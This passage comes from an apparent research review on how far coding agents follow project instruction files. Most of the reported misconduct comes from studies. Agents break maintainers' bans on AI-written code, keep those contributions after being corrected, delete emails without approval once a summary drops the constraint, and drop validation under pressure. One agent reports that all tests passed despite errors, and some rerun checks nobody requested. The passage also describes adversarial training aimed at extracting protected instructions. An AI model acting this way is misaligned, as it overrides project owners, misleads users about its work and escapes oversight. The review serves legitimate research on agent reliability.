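The contrast between the two model families is doubtful too. GPT-5.4 never left a textbook program unchanged before the tenth turn, so practically every stop claim it made must have come with an edit. Its rate of 16% makes sense only if programs on which it made no such claim count as zero. The GPT rates may therefore be low because these models seldom claimed to be finished, rather than because they stopped editing when they made that claim.

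The edits alone give a firmer result. On the textbook programs, Opus 4.8 left the code unchanged sooner than any other model, at about the third turn on average. But when the user kept asking without giving a new reason to edit, it resumed and changed, on average, 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained.

### The request against the rule

In RepoComplianceBench, a ban on contributing also conflicted with the user's request to fix an issue, while a disclosure rule did not. An agent that ranks the user above the repository's files would disclose when told to and contribute despite a ban, which is roughly what happened. Unblocked, a software company, points out that the AGENTS.md specification endorses this ranking: "explicit user chat prompts override everything". By that standard, an agent that fixes the bug despite a ban in AGENTS.md is following the format's own order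 of priority, even though the maintainers will see a breach.

Models don't always rank the request first, though. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues with nine older models and four invented conflicts, user instructions and project files tied exactly. Rank also doesn't explain the feedback results, because the correction came in the session, after the request, and agents still kept 104 of 117 banned contributions. It is unclear how the correction was worded. Yang, He and Zhou describe it in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw. An agent told to fix a submission could easily think it should edit it again.

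What the agent has been told counts as success may matter more than who gave the instruction. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports about bugs that the repository had already fixed. Agents edited the working code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then varied the request for two of the models:

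| Request | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce it; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 detected that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two requests (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but only one of them included inaction as an acceptable result. That wording also made both models more likely to leave broken code alone when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or wrongly. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6% of these cases, up from 77.3%.

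RepoComplianceBench had no equivalent condition for bans. It quoted what the project forbids, without telling the agent that declining and explaining why would complete the task. Yang, He and Zhou suggest that training never rewarded agents for stopping, and Gloaguen and colleagues similarly suspect that the cause is training on tasks that always require a change. Neither study tested this by training a model. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) did train a model, but on the related skill of asking for help. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-chosen questions improved both the model's questions and its success on the tasks.

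### Handing a step to a person

The hand-off result in RepoComplianceBench is based on nine or ten runs per agent. Zero compliant runs out of nine is consistent with a true compliance rate as high as 33.6%, whereas zero out of 30 would lower that limit to 11.6%. Pooling all 37 runs provides less evidence than 37 independent runs would, because the agents all worked on the same few issues.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report far more data on a related situation. They gave eight models repair tasks that nobody could complete without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. With the basic tools, agents used up their entire allowance or hit another built-in limit in 34.0% of runs. Adding a tool for passing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced this to 6.7%. Use of the tool ranged from 20% of blocked runs for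 the smaller Qwen3-Coder to 94% for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Coding agents can evidently hand work over when the harness gives them a definite way to do it and there is no other good way to end the task. A hand-off rule in a real project is harder to follow because the agent can do the reserved step itself. *BABA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to that case, although its agents arrange medical care rather than write code. They read the guidance on obtaining consent in 76% of runs, but often went ahead without the patient's permission even after reading it.

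### Ordinary prohibitions

Agents neglect bans on AI contributions, but they don't neglect prohibitions in general. Huang and colleagues found that models broke 20.8% of rules that forbid something or set a maximum, and 23.8% of rules that demand something or set a minimum. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, 91.2% of 2,640 trials passed every check for forbidden actions and protected data. Some evidence suggests that prohibitions wear off faster than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that three of four models increasingly broke formatting prohibitions as a conversation grew, while they kept following formatting requirements. Still, none of these results resembles the near-total failure on hand-offs and bans on AI contributions.

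The most likely reason for the difference is that an agent can obey most prohibitions and still deliver what the user asked for. For example, the agent can follow Rule 5 of the date library and still fix the bug if it corrects the leap-day table by hand. Rule 5 becomes an instruction to stop only if the agent decides that it needs an outside package, because then it must leave the bug unfixed until a maintainer replies.

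## Cheap instructions and costly ones

Agents almost never keep bans and hand-off rules, which are also among the most demanding rules because an agent that keeps them may finish with nothing to submit. This suggests that the more demanding a rule is, the less likely agents are to follow it, which is a simpler explanation than a difference between rules that require adding something and rules that require stopping. Testing it requires a definition of "demanding", since a rule can be demanding in one respect and easy in another.

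### What a rule can cost

The burden of an instruction is whatever an agent must use up or give up to follow it, compared with the same run without it. The four parts of this burden are effort, repetition, exposure and loss.

Effort covers extra tool calls, time and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, write the bill for a run of N model calls as

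C = Σₖ (p_U·Uₖ + p_R·Rₖ + p_W·Wₖ + p_O·Oₖ) + C_tool

Here Uₖ is the number of new input tokens in call k, Rₖ is the number read from a cache of input the model has already processed, Wₖ is the number written to that cache, and Oₖ is the number of output tokens. Each p is a price per token, and C_tool covers any fees for the tools themselves.

Running a test suite on the developer's own machine adds to the model bill, even though the run itself is free. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that the model call after each tool call rereads the whole context, including all earlier output. If a run starts with *c* tokens and each call adds *a* more, *n* calls read *nc* + *an*(*n*−1)/2 tokens, so the total grows with the square of the number of calls.

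Suppose the agent working on the date library starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 1,000 per call and makes 30 calls. It reads about 1.04 million tokens in total. Running `make test` at the end adds one more call, which reads 50,000 tokens, or about 5% more. Running it after the tenth call adds about 130,000 tokens, of which 30,000 are for the call itself and 100,000 are for the next 20 calls to reread its 5,000 tokens of output.

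Time can vary far more than token use. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) rates the relative burden of different checks, mainly by the time they take. In its slow-checking scenario, a syntax check rates 1, a few public tests 2, a review by a language model 5, and the full test suite 90.

An instruction takes more effort to follow the more often the agent must act on it. In a preliminary experiment on 500 bug-fixing tasks, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step an agent took raised the cost to 2.32 times the baseline. Checking only 4% of steps raised it to 1.29 times, and the agent solved about as many tasks (76.6% against 76.0%).

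Exposure is the risk that a check reveals a failure, which the agent must then repair or report. Loss is whatever the agent has to abandon, such as a pull request in a project that bans AI-written code. The five rules of the date library differ on all four parts:

| Rule | Effort | Repetition | Exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | One call and its output; seconds to an hour | Each task, and again after repairs | A failing test | None directly |
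| 2. `fix:` prefix | A few tokens | Each commit | None | None |
| 3. Disclose AI use | One sentence | Each pull request | None in the code | None, if the project accepts AI work |
| 4. Leave old tests alone | None; it saves an edit | Each time an old test fails | A failure that an edit would hide | A fully passing suite |
| 5. Ask about dependencies | One message and a wait | Each new dependency | None | Possibly the quickest fix |

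Rule 4 shows why a single scale can't measure the burden of following an instruction. Following Rule 4 uses fewer tokens than breaking it, but can leave the agent without a passing result.

The developer pays for each run, and a model has no obvious reason to economise unless its prompt states a limit, its harness enforces one, or its training penalised long runs. Training can make agents economise. *CARE-PO* (2026) penalises tool calls in the training reward, and at its low-effort setting agents made roughly a quarter to a half as many calls.

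### Cheap rules broken, expensive checks repeated

The effort an instruction takes doesn't fully explain whether agents follow it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents omitted a one-line marker comment more often as they wrote more code, even though the comment takes only a few tokens.

Models can also differ widely in how often they follow an instruction that takes them similar effort. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, GPT-5.5 nearly always ran the required checks unaided and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever did, although running the commands can't have taken much more effort for one model than for the other. GPT-5.3-Codex was also able to run the checks, since it did so every time after one corrective message.

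Agents also run checks that nobody asked for. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) describes an agent that was told to run one test file once. All 38 tests passed, and the agent ran the file again. Another agent, asked whether the tests passed, ran tests for 284 seconds, got 1,426 passes and four errors, and replied that all tests had passed. In a case from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), an agent responded to a similar question by running `make test`, which stopped with 86 errors, although one test file would have been enough. These examples are hand-picked and don't show how common the behaviour is.

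Weinberger and Hozez provide better evidence, from 4,644 runs with seven models, 24 coding tasks and two main harnesses. They changed the wording of the request but not the task. An instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 on the six open models, without a credible gain in success. Wording that demanded unusual certainty led to about 1.75 extra tool calls after the agent had succeeded, and in the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. A longer prompt that only repeated the task used about the same resources as the original, so the agents were responding to the extra work requested rather than the extra text.

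In the same study, the 213 runs with the most redundant checking had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none, and were no more successful. Some of that gap may come from runs that went badly for other reasons and accumulated checks. Testing also varied by harness, with test runs making up about half of all tool calls in Claude Code and 22% in the other harness, PI.DEV.

The choice that looks lazy can even be the slower one. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that is instructed to split any full test run across several processor cores. The paper reports that agents otherwise take "the path of least resistance" and run a single test command, which is much slower. It gives no measurements for this, but if it is right, the agents avoid a complicated command without saving any time.

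### Experiments with prices and budgets

A fair test would vary only the cost of an action. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest, though it tested web searches rather than coding. It gave models 500 questions, a notional budget of $10,000 and a price per search, which ranged from zero to the whole budget. One version of the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford. The other gave the same prices and totals but left the model to work that number out.

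When the prompt stated how much of the budget remained, most models searched less as the price per search rose, but they systematically overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget. Gemma3-27B and another Qwen model often exceeded theirs, even at prices above $50, where the budget covers at most 200 searches. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, none controlled its spending.

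So a stated price can influence a model, but habit seems at least as strong. With no price in the prompt, Llama3.2-3B searched for all 500 questions in one set and Mistral3.1-24B searched for none, and both responded weakly to prices. A higher price also meant fewer permitted searches, so the results can't separate sensitivity to price from obedience to a limit.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) limited how many checks models could make but did not penalize them for checking. Six models each inherited six short notes from earlier sessions and could look up the original records behind only some of them before making a business decision. One note ruled out a discount, but in half of the cases a newer record had lifted that ban, and one lookup was enough to find the change.

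| Lookups allowed | Runs that checked the key record | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

With a tight limit on lookups, the models checked this record less often than chance would predict, and with a looser limit they checked it more often. In the main experiment, which allowed two lookups, every model used both elsewhere, so they weren't skipping this record to save lookups.

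Adding one sentence had as large an effect as raising the lookup budget. In a version with three prohibiting notes, Nakayashiki added a sentence telling the models to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options. With two lookups allowed, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150.

A follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), allowed a single lookup and varied how a directive identified the record to check. Claude Opus 5 checked the record in 0 of 40 runs when the directive gave only the record's identifier, and in 40 of 40 when the directive described the kind of record to look for. Adding the identifier after the description reduced this to 2 of 40. In a later experiment with that combined form, allowing a second lookup raised the rate by 92 percentage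 points. A lookup took the same effort under every wording, so effort can't explain the difference between 0 and 40.

Experiments on coding agents have mostly set hard limits on resources rather than penalizing agents for using more. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three agents between 60 and 600 seconds to write test code. At 60 seconds, the average score for whether the Java tests ran was 10.5%, and the agents completed an average of 7.5 rounds of interaction, compared with 18.4 at 300 seconds. The deadline cut off their usual cycle of writing, running and repairing, which is different from deciding to skip a check. Not every agent used the extra time when it was available, and one used barely more tokens on the Python tasks at the longest limit.

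*EnvHarness* (2026) describes a case closer to a slow test suite. In one of its training environments, any attempt to run the whole suite ends in a simulated timeout after 60 seconds. The lesson recorded for the agent was to run the specific test file instead, rather than skip testing. For the date library, this would mean running only the tests for `parse_date`, which could confirm the leap-day fix but would still break rule 1.

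Weinberger and Hozez told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. On clearly specified tasks, the agents diagnosed and validated their work as before. On an ambiguous task, they failed hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs, against 0 of 5 normally, because they hadn't consulted a requirements file in the repository. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but it's plausible that agents told to limit their work will first skip checks whose value isn't obvious in advance.

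Agents also neglect instructions under other kinds of pressure, but the effort of following them is less clearly the reason. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents gave way every time a simulated impatient user pressed them to drop validation, but that user was asking for the omission. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents break more constraints when planning travel. Both changes add work, but they also make the task more difficult.

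None of these experiments gives a coding agent the same standing instruction while varying only the time or effort needed to follow it. A direct test would be easy to build by keeping the wording of rule 1 and adding a delay to `make test`.

### What instruction files add to the bill

Real instruction files provide a less controlled test, because many of their rules require extra work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without such files for four combinations of agent and model. The agents' own setup commands generated the files for 300 tasks from popular Python projects, and the projects' developers had supplied them for 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects.

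The files made no significant difference to success. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%, all within the range of chance. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% and 23%. These are the costs per task with developers' files:

| Agent and model | No file | Developers' file | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.30 | 13% |
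| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.54 | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.19 | 6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | 15% |

The average of these four increases is 19%, though Gloaguen and colleagues describe the increase from developers' files as at most 19%. The $0.54 figure for GPT-5.2 is also very uncertain, with a margin of $0.23.

In the trajectories, agents with a file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the project's own tools more, which explains much of the cost. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This contrast overstates the effect of the mention, because projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it. Still, the comparison with runs without a file suggests that mentioning uv increases its use. GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with developers'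 files.

Some of the extra work had nothing to do with obedience. GPT-5.1 mini repeatedly searched for and reread instruction files already in its input. Because Gloaguen and colleagues counted tool calls, not how many rules agents kept or broke, their results can't show whether agents dropped the instructions in each file that required the most work. They do show that agents did a good deal of extra work without succeeding more often.

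*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The study ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median run was 28.6% shorter (70 seconds against 99) and produced 16.6% fewer output tokens. Yet Gloaguen and colleagues saw their largest cost increase with a closely related model in the same harness.

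This is partly because the two studies measured different things. Runs in Lulla and colleagues' study used an average of about 350,000 input tokens and fewer than 6,000 output tokens. Median input was 3.4% higher with the file, but the difference was not statistically significant. An agent can therefore finish sooner and write less without a comparable saving in money. Lulla and colleagues don't report costs in dollars.

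The files and tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues chose files that described the project, its structure and its conventions, and they limited the tasks to 100 changed lines in at most five files. They suspect that the descriptions saved agents some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that benefit but found that agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the relevant code, or more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) adds that the study that found shorter runs did not control for how the file's text reached the model.

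Lulla and colleagues also didn't evaluate correctness, beyond inspecting 50 results to confirm that they contained substantial changes. A run could be shorter because the agent skipped a necessary step or because it found the right file sooner. Both results could still be true, since a file can save some searching while requiring additional tests, and whether the run gets shorter or longer overall will depend on what the file says. The study by Gloaguen and colleagues is more informative about whether extra work deters agents, because it traces the added steps.

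### Loss matters more than effort

There is little evidence that the effort an instruction ordinarily takes causes agents to neglect it. Agents omit a comment that would take a few tokens, repeat test runs they don't need, and follow instruction files that raise costs by a fifth. A hard limit can stop them from finishing a check, and a stated budget can change which checks they choose, but neither explains why an agent with time and tokens to spare leaves out a disclosure.

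Bans on AI-written code most clearly separate the effort of following an instruction from what is lost by following it. Refusing a banned task takes one message, about the least work a run can involve, whereas breaking the ban means finding the bug, fixing it and writing a pull request. Agents still hardly ever refused, even when AGENTS.md quoted the ban from the start. The only loss from refusing at that point is the result the user requested, since no work has been done yet.

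Rules that leave this result intact don't carry the same penalty. When Dang and colleagues gave agents project policies, compliance improved and the share of tasks solved changed by less than 2%. The best-performing agent still broke about 30% of the policies, so agents may break rules even when following them has little effect on how many tasks they solve.

The tests with bugs that had already been fixed also point to loss. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that Gloaguen and colleagues did not find significant. The prompt that made inaction an acceptable result, and so removed most of the loss, had a much larger effect than the extra reasoning.

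The evidence is therefore strongest for loss, although a rule that takes away the requested result also conflicts with the request, and no experiment has separated the two effects. The effect of repetition is uncertain because a rule that applies to every function also applies over a longer session. The effect of exposure is also uncertain because none of these studies varied whether a required check would fail while holding constant the effort it took. RepoComplianceBench can't resolve this because it also accepted checks that failed.

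## Wording, position, number of rules and length of session

Agents also break rules that take almost no effort to follow and don't affect the requested result. Competition with the task can't explain these failures, but forgetting might. A rule can lose influence as code and command output accumulate after it in the model's input, or it can drop out of the input when the harness shortens a long session. In both cases, compliance should start high and then fall, and repeating the rule should restore it.

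### One comment in 16,050 functions

Damon McMillan ran the largest controlled test of this, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (May 2026). McMillan used the instruction file to tell Claude Code to make `// @tracked` the first line of every function it wrote or changed, and gave an internal audit system as the reason. A script checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. In sessions without the instruction, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the compliance rate equals the increase due to the instruction.

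McMillan varied four features of the file, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web application:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
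| A second file forbids such comments | no, yes | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis favours "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and number of files. The comment did 5.9 percentage points better on line 2 than on line 250, with a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, so the true difference could be anything from zero to almost 12 points. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points mistakes the margin of error for the largest possible effect.

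Research from before 2025 found that models used facts at the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. That pattern does not appear here, though even 250 lines is short compared with the inputs in that research.

Most real files fall within the tested range. McMillan estimates that 250 lines contain two to three thousand tokens, which puts the longest file tested at roughly 3,000 to 4,500 words. Only about a tenth of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census exceed 3,000 words. Anthropic advises keeping a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence", but it gives no measurements, and this experiment found no such reduction.

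However, the result covers only one rule, which is hard to misunderstand and easy to spot in a file. McMillan filled the longer files with typical project guidance and didn't check whether the agent followed any of it. An agent might well overlook a vaguer rule in a 500-line file, or one that applies only once, at the end of a run.

The task affected how often agents marked functions far more than the file did. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when building an analytics dashboard and 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved about the same number of functions per session (15.0 and 17.5). The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to that.

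### Fading within a session

The odds that the agent would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment has about a 64% chance by the fifteenth function. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and calls it exploratory. The decline varied widely by task. The odds fell by 16.9% per function on the dashboard and 4.5% on the sidebar, but showed no overall decline when the agent added a login system.

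The agents seem to have applied the rule more and more selectively rather than forgotten it, although the experiment can't show why. After the first omission, they still added the comment to 55.0% of the functions that followed. On the dashboard, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but it stayed high throughout in files that defined whole pages and layouts. An agent that had forgotten the rule would have stopped adding the comment in both kinds of file.

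Half of the sessions with an omission had their first one by the fourth function. An agent that skipped one function in six at random would also have a median first omission at the fourth, so this doesn't mean that something goes wrong around that point.

Partial compliance can look like total neglect when each session is scored as a whole. On the three larger tasks, agents marked 62% of functions, yet McMillan's totals imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions contained an omission, so at most 2.3% of sessions complied fully.

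Other studies of long sessions also find a more complicated pattern than gradual fading. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined how coding agents talk about themselves, not whether they follow rules, and found that changes could already be present at the earliest point measured. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents broke more constraints when pressured to favour a competing value, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

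### The same rule in four phrasings

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the marker comment to Python and worded the rule in four ways. The study used 86 tasks from 10 repositories, added the rule as the last line of each project's own instruction file, and ran every combination three times. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent had added or changed carried the comment, so the study's compliance rates aren't comparable with McMillan's.

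| Style and wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the marker | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
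| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two open models ran in Qwen Code, so the open models' low rates may be due to the models, the harness or the combination of the two.

Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions under one wording of the rule and 17.3% under another. All four wordings required the same work and appeared in the same place in the file, so neither the effort of compliance nor its effect on the task can explain the difference. Wording evidently affects how reliably an agent follows a rule, at least for some models. Opus 5 was much less sensitive, with a spread of 14 percentage points.

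The conditional version did significantly worse than both the direct and the reasoned versions for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose compliance was too low for a comparison. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether its action meets the condition. But the direct version also has a condition, since it covers only functions the agent adds or modifies. Putting the condition first may make the rule sound like an exception, or the agent may read the rule at the start, before it has modified anything, and not return to it.

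The specific wording, rather than the style, may also explain these results. Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one text per style. The two texts that worked better both contain the word "every", while the conditional and the prohibition refer to "a Python function". An agent that marked most but not all of its functions would fail the session, so "every" could matter a good deal. An agent could also read the prohibition as an order to leave unmarked functions alone. Researchers would need to test several texts per style to separate the effect of style from that of wording.

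Adding a reason to a directive made no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's and raised gpt-oss-120b's. Three-quarters of directives in real files come without a reason, but given these mixed results, that is unlikely to explain much of their neglect.

### More rules at once

McMillan's longer files added text around one measured rule. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, varied the number of rules that a model had to follow at the same time. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required closing sentence or a forbidden word, and a program checked each one. These are the shares of essays that kept every rule:

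| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The collapse is partly a result of the scoring, because a single breach stops an essay from counting as perfect. If breaches are independent, Sonnet 5's result for 10 rules implies that it kept each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of essays with 40 rules would have been perfect. Only 23.8% were, which implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule, so compliance with each rule fell only slightly. The longer lists contained a smaller share of the hardest rules, which may hide some of the decline. They also made the essay harder to write, since more required words had to fit into a fixed length, so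 some breaches may have had other causes than forgetting.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same contrast with fewer instructions, including in a coding test. As instructions are added, the share of responses that follow every instruction drops steeply, while the share of individual instructions followed falls more slowly. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov reviews in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words. Few projects have close to 500 rules. An average file has about thirty, and only some of them apply to a given task.

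Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message had no consistent effect in Eliav's experiment. With 160 rules, Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Markdown formatting gave no reliable advantage over plain text.

Two other 2026 studies in Kutomanov's review bear more directly on forgetting, although neither tested coding agents. Mittal gave models a demanding task alongside formatting requirements, and compliance fell by 2–21% overall and by up to 50% for requirements due at the end of the answer. When requirements accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%, as we would expect if the models had forgotten it. In SEQUOR, accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations by more than 11% for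 a single constraint and by more than 38% for several at once. It isn't clear whether compliance falls faster for prohibitions or requirements, because Mittal found that it hardly fell for prohibitions, whereas Gamage found that it fell faster for prohibitions than for requirements.

### What a summary leaves out

The second kind of forgetting happens during compaction, when the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary and the rule drops out of the input entirely. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need.

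In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents in OpenCode rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary of a session omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. A later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out, so omissions accumulate. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, because those that summarise most often supply more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

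Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users stated 269 constraints before a summary. The next summary lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the tests" that way.

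For *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted constraints in long conversations. The summaries and other shortening methods they tested kept 17% of these on average. In coding trajectories with constraints from real bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%. Salle and colleagues found far smaller losses (19% overall) in real sessions. The difference may be because many of the summarisers Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested were small open models, and because they built some of the long conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics.

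Wang and colleagues also showed that the loss changes behaviour. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary dropped the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Restating the constraint after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found that agents overstepped their limits when a summary omitted the constraints, but not when it kept them.

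In Claude Code, rules in a project's main instruction file mostly survive summarising, because the agent rereads the root CLAUDE.md afterwards. According to Anthropic, rules in subfolder files and rules tied to particular file paths are lost when the conversation is summarised, and return only when the agent next works on a matching file. If the date library kept rule 4 in its tests folder, the rule would return when the agent opened a test, in time to be applied. If rule 1 were kept there too, it could be missing when the agent was about to declare the task done.

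### Rules broken from the start

Forgetting should leave many rules partly followed, and the two peaks that Voria and colleagues found in real commits conflict with this less than they seem to. Their scripts gave one verdict per commit, and McMillan's sessions show that an agent can follow a rule in most functions and still fail nearly every such check. Agents may therefore have partly followed some of the rules that had no compliant commits.

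This doesn't help with rules that call for a single decision. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents hardly ever refused banned work, even when AGENTS.md quoted the ban. The ban applied before the first edit, so its effect had little time to fade. Even after a reminder that named the rule, agents kept most of their banned contributions.

Failures to follow the verification rules in the same study look more like forgetting. Quoting the rules in AGENTS.md at the start hardly helped, but one message at the end of the run repaired nearly all the failures. The required checks come after the agent has read and written a great deal, and in Mittal's tests compliance suffered most for requirements at the end of an answer. However, the message was more than a reminder, because it specified exactly what the agent had failed to do. A better test would be to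 repeat the original rule just before the agent finishes, without mentioning any failure.

On current evidence, forgetting can explain much of why agents only partly follow easy, repeated rules, and why they lose instructions that a developer gave only in conversation. It can't explain why agents break the rules they break most consistently, because the text of those rules is still in the input when they break them, often from the first edit.

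## When an instruction competes with the request, the code or another rule

An agent may neglect a rule that is still in its input because the rule conflicts with something else there, such as the developer's request, the code the agent reads, another rule or a message that arrives during the work. AI companies train their models to settle some of these conflicts by ranking the texts by source.

### The ranking that models learn

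Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a stranger's text could steer a model as easily as its developer's could. They suggested training models to follow the more privileged instruction in a conflict, with system messages ranked first, then user messages, then tool output. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the current version, the "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level.

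Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the system message. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some reply satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with everything above it. If the system message requires valid JSON (a strict data format) and the user asks for a list of cities, the model should return the cities as JSON. If the user also asks for plain prose, the model should ignore that part of the request.

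This formula doesn't settle conflicts between a project's rules and the request, because the two usually have the same role, so the hierarchy alone doesn't explain why agents nearly always follow the request when a project bans AI-written code.

Guo and colleagues taught models the ranking through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Each exercise pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a lower-ranking message that a second model writes to get the first to break it. A short program grades the answer. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

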